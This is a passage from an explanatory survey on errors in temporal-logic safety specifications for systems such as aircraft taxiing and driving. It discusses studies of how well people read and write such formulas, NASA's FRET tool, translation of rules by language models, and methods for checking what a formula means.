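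The third error is an interval that ends too early. In the simulator that Fremont and colleagues used, TaxiNet lost the line at an intersection that begins about 1,350 m along the runway. An aircraft that starts at 1,150 m and moves at 5 m/s gets there after 40 seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the runway (m) | 1,150 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,350 | 1,400 |
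| Cross-track error p (m) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7.5 |

This invented run satisfies G[0,30](|p| ≤ 1.5) by a margin of one metre. The problem is worse when the interval starts after the recording ends. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats "always" over an empty interval as true, with infinite robustness. Under that convention, every 30-second recording passes G[40,60](|p| ≤ 1.5).

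Published formulas contain similar slips. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for automated parking in English: if the car is not stopped, it has not sensed a red light within the last second. The paper's formula instead forbids the car to be moving if it sensed a red light more than a second ago and has not stopped since. A car that sensed the light half a second ago and is still braking violates the English rule but satisfies the formula. The formula is more sensible, since no car stops instantly, but a reader can only guess which rule the engineers wanted.

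Grover and colleagues describe a robot's gradual approach to a wall with one clause per second. From 0 to 1 seconds, the robot must be between 2 and 1.5 m from the wall; from 1 to 2 seconds, it must be between 1.5 and 1 m away, and so on. The first two clauses both apply at exactly one second, so the robot must then be exactly 1.5 m from the wall, and no run can have a robustness above zero.

### How well people read temporal logic

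Many researchers recommend temporal logic, saying people can read it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors. They then tested the claim on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting position and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's movements, and participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. They could answer that the formula was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose. The formulas appeared as symbols, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

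Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 formulas in the pool were valid. Participants leaned towards "valid" and were wrong more often than right when a formula allowed the blue team to lose, which is the dangerous mistake in a safety review.

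The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the only problem. Participants familiar with formal methods tended to do somewhat better, but were equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

The game was new to everyone, and there were few experts. An engineer who has worked on taxiing for years would know which runs to worry about. On the other hand, the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols, and many traffic rules are longer.

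The same laboratory later tested whether practice helps. Of 55 new participants, some had to draw example paths before judging a formula, and some of these also learned whether each path satisfied it. Those who drew paths took about twice as long as the control group and got 66% to 67% right, compared with 62%, not a significant difference. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would score 50%.

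Writing formulas is harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers to translate between English and linear temporal logic:

| Group | Wrong when translating into English | Wrong when translating into logic |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, a year later | 24% | 47% |

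The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". For example, someone might translate "whenever the pilot brakes, the system switches off in the next step" as brake → X off, which applies only to the first moment of the run.

Another error was to put "always" inside "until", as in G(red) U ¬red for "the light is red until it goes off". The first part requires the light to stay red forever, so it can't go off later. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but it does hold in one case, when the light is off at the first moment, because "until" then requires nothing of its first part.

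A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), included 24 people from a symposium on temporal logic and its research circle. About a third of the formulas they wrote were wrong, though many had only 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire. For "red is on exactly once", several wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that red is on at some point and stays off afterwards, but allows it to have been on any number of times before. When the same group judged whether a given run satisfied a formula, only 8% of the answers were wrong.

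*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents LTL Tutor, a teaching program the researchers have since built using these recorded mistakes.

### Requirements in structured English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues) describes how the tool translates each sentence into temporal logic, explains its exact meaning in words and a diagram, and simulates the formula so that engineers can check that it matches what they meant.

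For years, FRET could not express probabilities. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added a field for them. A sentence now has up to seven fields, of which the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. The taxiway requirement could fill them like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
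| Scope | In auto_taxi mode |
| Condition | (none) |
| Component | the aircraft |
| Shall | shall |
| Probability | with probability >= 0.999 |
| Timing | always |
| Response | satisfy deviation <= 1.5 |

FRET's output is in PCTL*, an extension of PCTL that allows any linear temporal formula inside the P operator. Applying the paper's translation rules to this sentence and simplifying the result gives

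P≥1 [G(auto_taxi begins → P≥0.999 [(deviation ≤ 1.5) W ¬auto_taxi])].

W is a weak form of "until" that does not require its second part to come true. The formula requires that each time automatic taxiing begins, the aircraft have at least a 0.999 probability of staying within the limit until the mode ends.

The risk limit applies to each period of automatic taxiing. If the pilot briefly takes over and hands back control twice during a run, the run has three periods, and the permitted risk for the whole run rises to about 0.3%. The engineer still has to specify which point on the aircraft is used to measure its deviation from the line, and choose the lighting and weather for the model.

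Leaving out "always" produces a valid sentence with a very different meaning. FRET's default timing is "eventually", so an aircraft that is within 1.5 m at a single moment would comply. The most common mistake in the study by Greenman and colleagues is therefore easy to make in FRETISH too.

Mavridou and colleagues considered several places for the probability. Suppose an aircraft strays beyond 1.5 m in one run out of 200 and then never comes back. The requirement is that an aircraft that strays should return within ten seconds with a probability of at least 0.99. With the probability at the front, this becomes

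P≥0.99 [G(|p| > 1.5 → F≤10 |p| ≤ 1.5)].

The aircraft meets this requirement because it never strays in 99.5% of runs, which therefore satisfy the part in brackets vacuously. In the other runs, it strays and fails to return. FRET instead puts the probability after the condition, as in G(|p| > 1.5 → P≥0.99 [F≤10 |p| ≤ 1.5]), and the aircraft fails this version of the requirement.

The formula in the paper's running example does not match its explanation. The example comes from the aerospace group RTX and requires that, whenever there is an incursion during automatic takeoff, the sensor-selection component detect it at the next moment with a probability above 0.99. The core of the formula is P>0.99 [X detected ∧ ¬last], where "last" is true at the final moment of takeoff mode. Mavridou and colleagues explain this as requiring detection at the next moment unless the present moment is the last.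 But ∧ means "and", so the condition in brackets fails at the last moment instead of allowing an exception. If takeoff mode has a 2% chance of ending at the next step, the probability in the formula cannot exceed 0.98, even with a perfect detector. The condition for "unless" would be X detected ∨ last.

Mavridou and colleagues prove that FRET always produces a grammatically correct formula. They also test all 560 combinations of fields on small random Markov chains, comparing the model checker's result with the one that FRET's definitions of the fields imply. Both checks concern the step from sentence to formula, so they can't detect when the requirement's author has picked the wrong field.

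FRET can also check whether any system could meet all the requirements in a set. It lets users file one requirement under another, but this has no logical effect, as *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) points out in applying the tool to a robot that helps people dress. An engineer who files an accuracy requirement for TaxiNet under the taxiway requirement still has to prove that meeting the first guarantees meeting the second.

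### Translation by language models

A language model can translate ordinary English directly into a formula. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) has several models each produce a formula in linear temporal logic for finite runs. The program converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula, and uses the automata to find runs that satisfy some of the formulas but not others. For example, if one model produced brake → X off and another produced G(brake → X off), a run in which the pilot first brakes at the third step and the system stays on would satisfy only the first formula. A judging step compares each such run with the English sentence, and the models revise their formulas.

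On benchmarks without ambiguous sentences, the method was 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier one. Saha and colleagues also found faults in the benchmarks. In one, 76 of the 100 test examples also appeared in the training data. Others contained sentences such as "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there", which leaves open whether a robot may pass through B before it reaches A. A similarly worded requirement to stop at a line and then enter a runway could be read as letting an aircraft enter the runway before it stops.

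Real rules are much harder to formalize than benchmark sentences. Saha and colleagues compared a benchmark whose entries average nine words with sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273. Four models agreed on the meaning of 87% of the benchmark sentences but only 25% of the legal sections. After refinement, 89 of the 106 formulas the researchers reviewed met a necessary condition for correctness. The other 17 were wrong, so at most 84% were correct.

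Comparing candidates also cannot reveal an error that they all share. If every model translates "stay near the line" as a limit on the estimated position instead of the actual position, no run will distinguish their formulas.

Zeng and colleagues use a language model to turn written descriptions of dangerous traffic situations, such as a car cutting in, into draft STL specifications. A type checker returns any errors for repair. Every clause must name the vehicle whose path it may change and the vehicles whose movements it may refer to. The car under test may not react before the attack begins. The descriptions led to at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could express.

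The type check would reject a clause that lets the tested car brake before the other car cuts in, but it cannot determine whether a following time of half a second or two seconds is dangerous. When Zeng and colleagues retrained a driving program on the generated scenarios, how much the program improved depended on the following time that a single clause required.

Conformal prediction, which Kapoor and colleagues used to set thresholds for image embeddings, could in principle give translation a statistical guarantee. The translator would use calibration data to rule out formulas, and refer the sentence to a person if more than one formula remained. But a guaranteed success rate of 95% would be an average over sentences like those used for calibration, so calibrating on nine-word robot commands would not guarantee that rate for a 273-word law. Even for similar sentences, the chance that 20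 independent translations are all correct would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A translation would also count as correct if it were equivalent to a formula that a person wrote, and people often get these formulas wrong.

A perfect translation doesn't supply missing numbers either. Bensalem and colleagues start from a sentence that requires a car to follow the centre of its lane with a maximum deviation, which may differ between straight roads and curves. Their formula is

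G((straight → d ≤ dev_st) ∧ (curve → d ≤ dev_cu)).

This formula matches the sentence, but dev_st and dev_cu still have no values. If a language model fills in 0.5 m, someone has to compare that number with the width of the lane and the car. A junction that the map labels neither straight nor curved would have no limit, because both conditions would be false.

### Ways of checking the meaning

People judge single runs far more reliably than they write formulas, so the most promising way to check a formula is to show them runs. FRET's simulator does this, and a program can also choose which runs to show. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that learns a formula from a person who only has to label runs as acceptable or not and answer questions in plain language. For the ten-second requirement, the weaving run alone would distinguish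 the two orders of the operators.

A verdict is more useful with an explanation. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) compute two kinds. The first is a set of events that is enough to guarantee the verdict, and the second is a set of events whose change would reverse it. For the aircraft that rolled across the grass, the first kind would contain only the estimates, all at or below 8 m, and not the speed. This should alert the engineer that the stopping rule played no part in the pass.

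Tests for vacuous truth check whether a formula holds only because its condition never occurs. Ilan Beer and colleagues published an efficient method in 1997. The basic idea is to replace part of the formula with something impossible and check it again. Replacing "stops within two seconds" with "false" gives G(|p̂| > 8 → false). If the system still satisfies the formula, |p̂| never exceeds 8, so the stopping rule has no effect. In testing, it also helps to count how often the condition occurs. If the aircraft strays in only three of 1,000 runs, a perfect record is evidence from only three recoveries.

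Falsification, the search for runs that violate a formula, is less suited to this purpose. It can expose a formula that is too strict, because an expert may find nothing wrong with a reported violation. But if a formula is too weak, the dangerous runs satisfy it, so the search does not report them. One remedy is to add a second, cruder rule and search for runs that satisfy the formula but break that rule. For the swapped operators, the program could search for a run that satisfies G F≤10(|p| ≤ 1.5) and violates G(|p| ≤ 10).

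The methods differ in which of the three errors they can find:

| Method | Operators swapped | Condition never occurs | Interval too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing runs to a person | if a run weaves | if a run leaves the taxiway | if the runs last long enough |
| Test for vacuous truth | no | yes | no |
| Search for violations of the formula | no | no | no |
| Search with a second rule | yes | yes | if the runs last long enough |

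All four methods use runs or models that somebody has already thought of. Experts in the field can add cases that these leave out. A pilot, for example, would point out that the nose and main wheels of a large aircraft take different paths through a bend, which no run on a straight simulated runway would show.

The way experts are asked may also matter. Because people tend to approve what they are shown, Siu and colleagues suggest showing experts several formulas and asking which is right, instead of asking whether a single formula is right. They also suggest learning from the training of auditors and lawyers, who look for ways to break rules. Their experiment did not test either idea.

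One participant in the later experiment at the same laboratory imagined a robot that was trying to lose and looked for a way it could. A reviewer can check a taxiing formula in the same way, by assuming that the controller is trying to leave the pavement and looking for a way it could do so while satisfying the formula.
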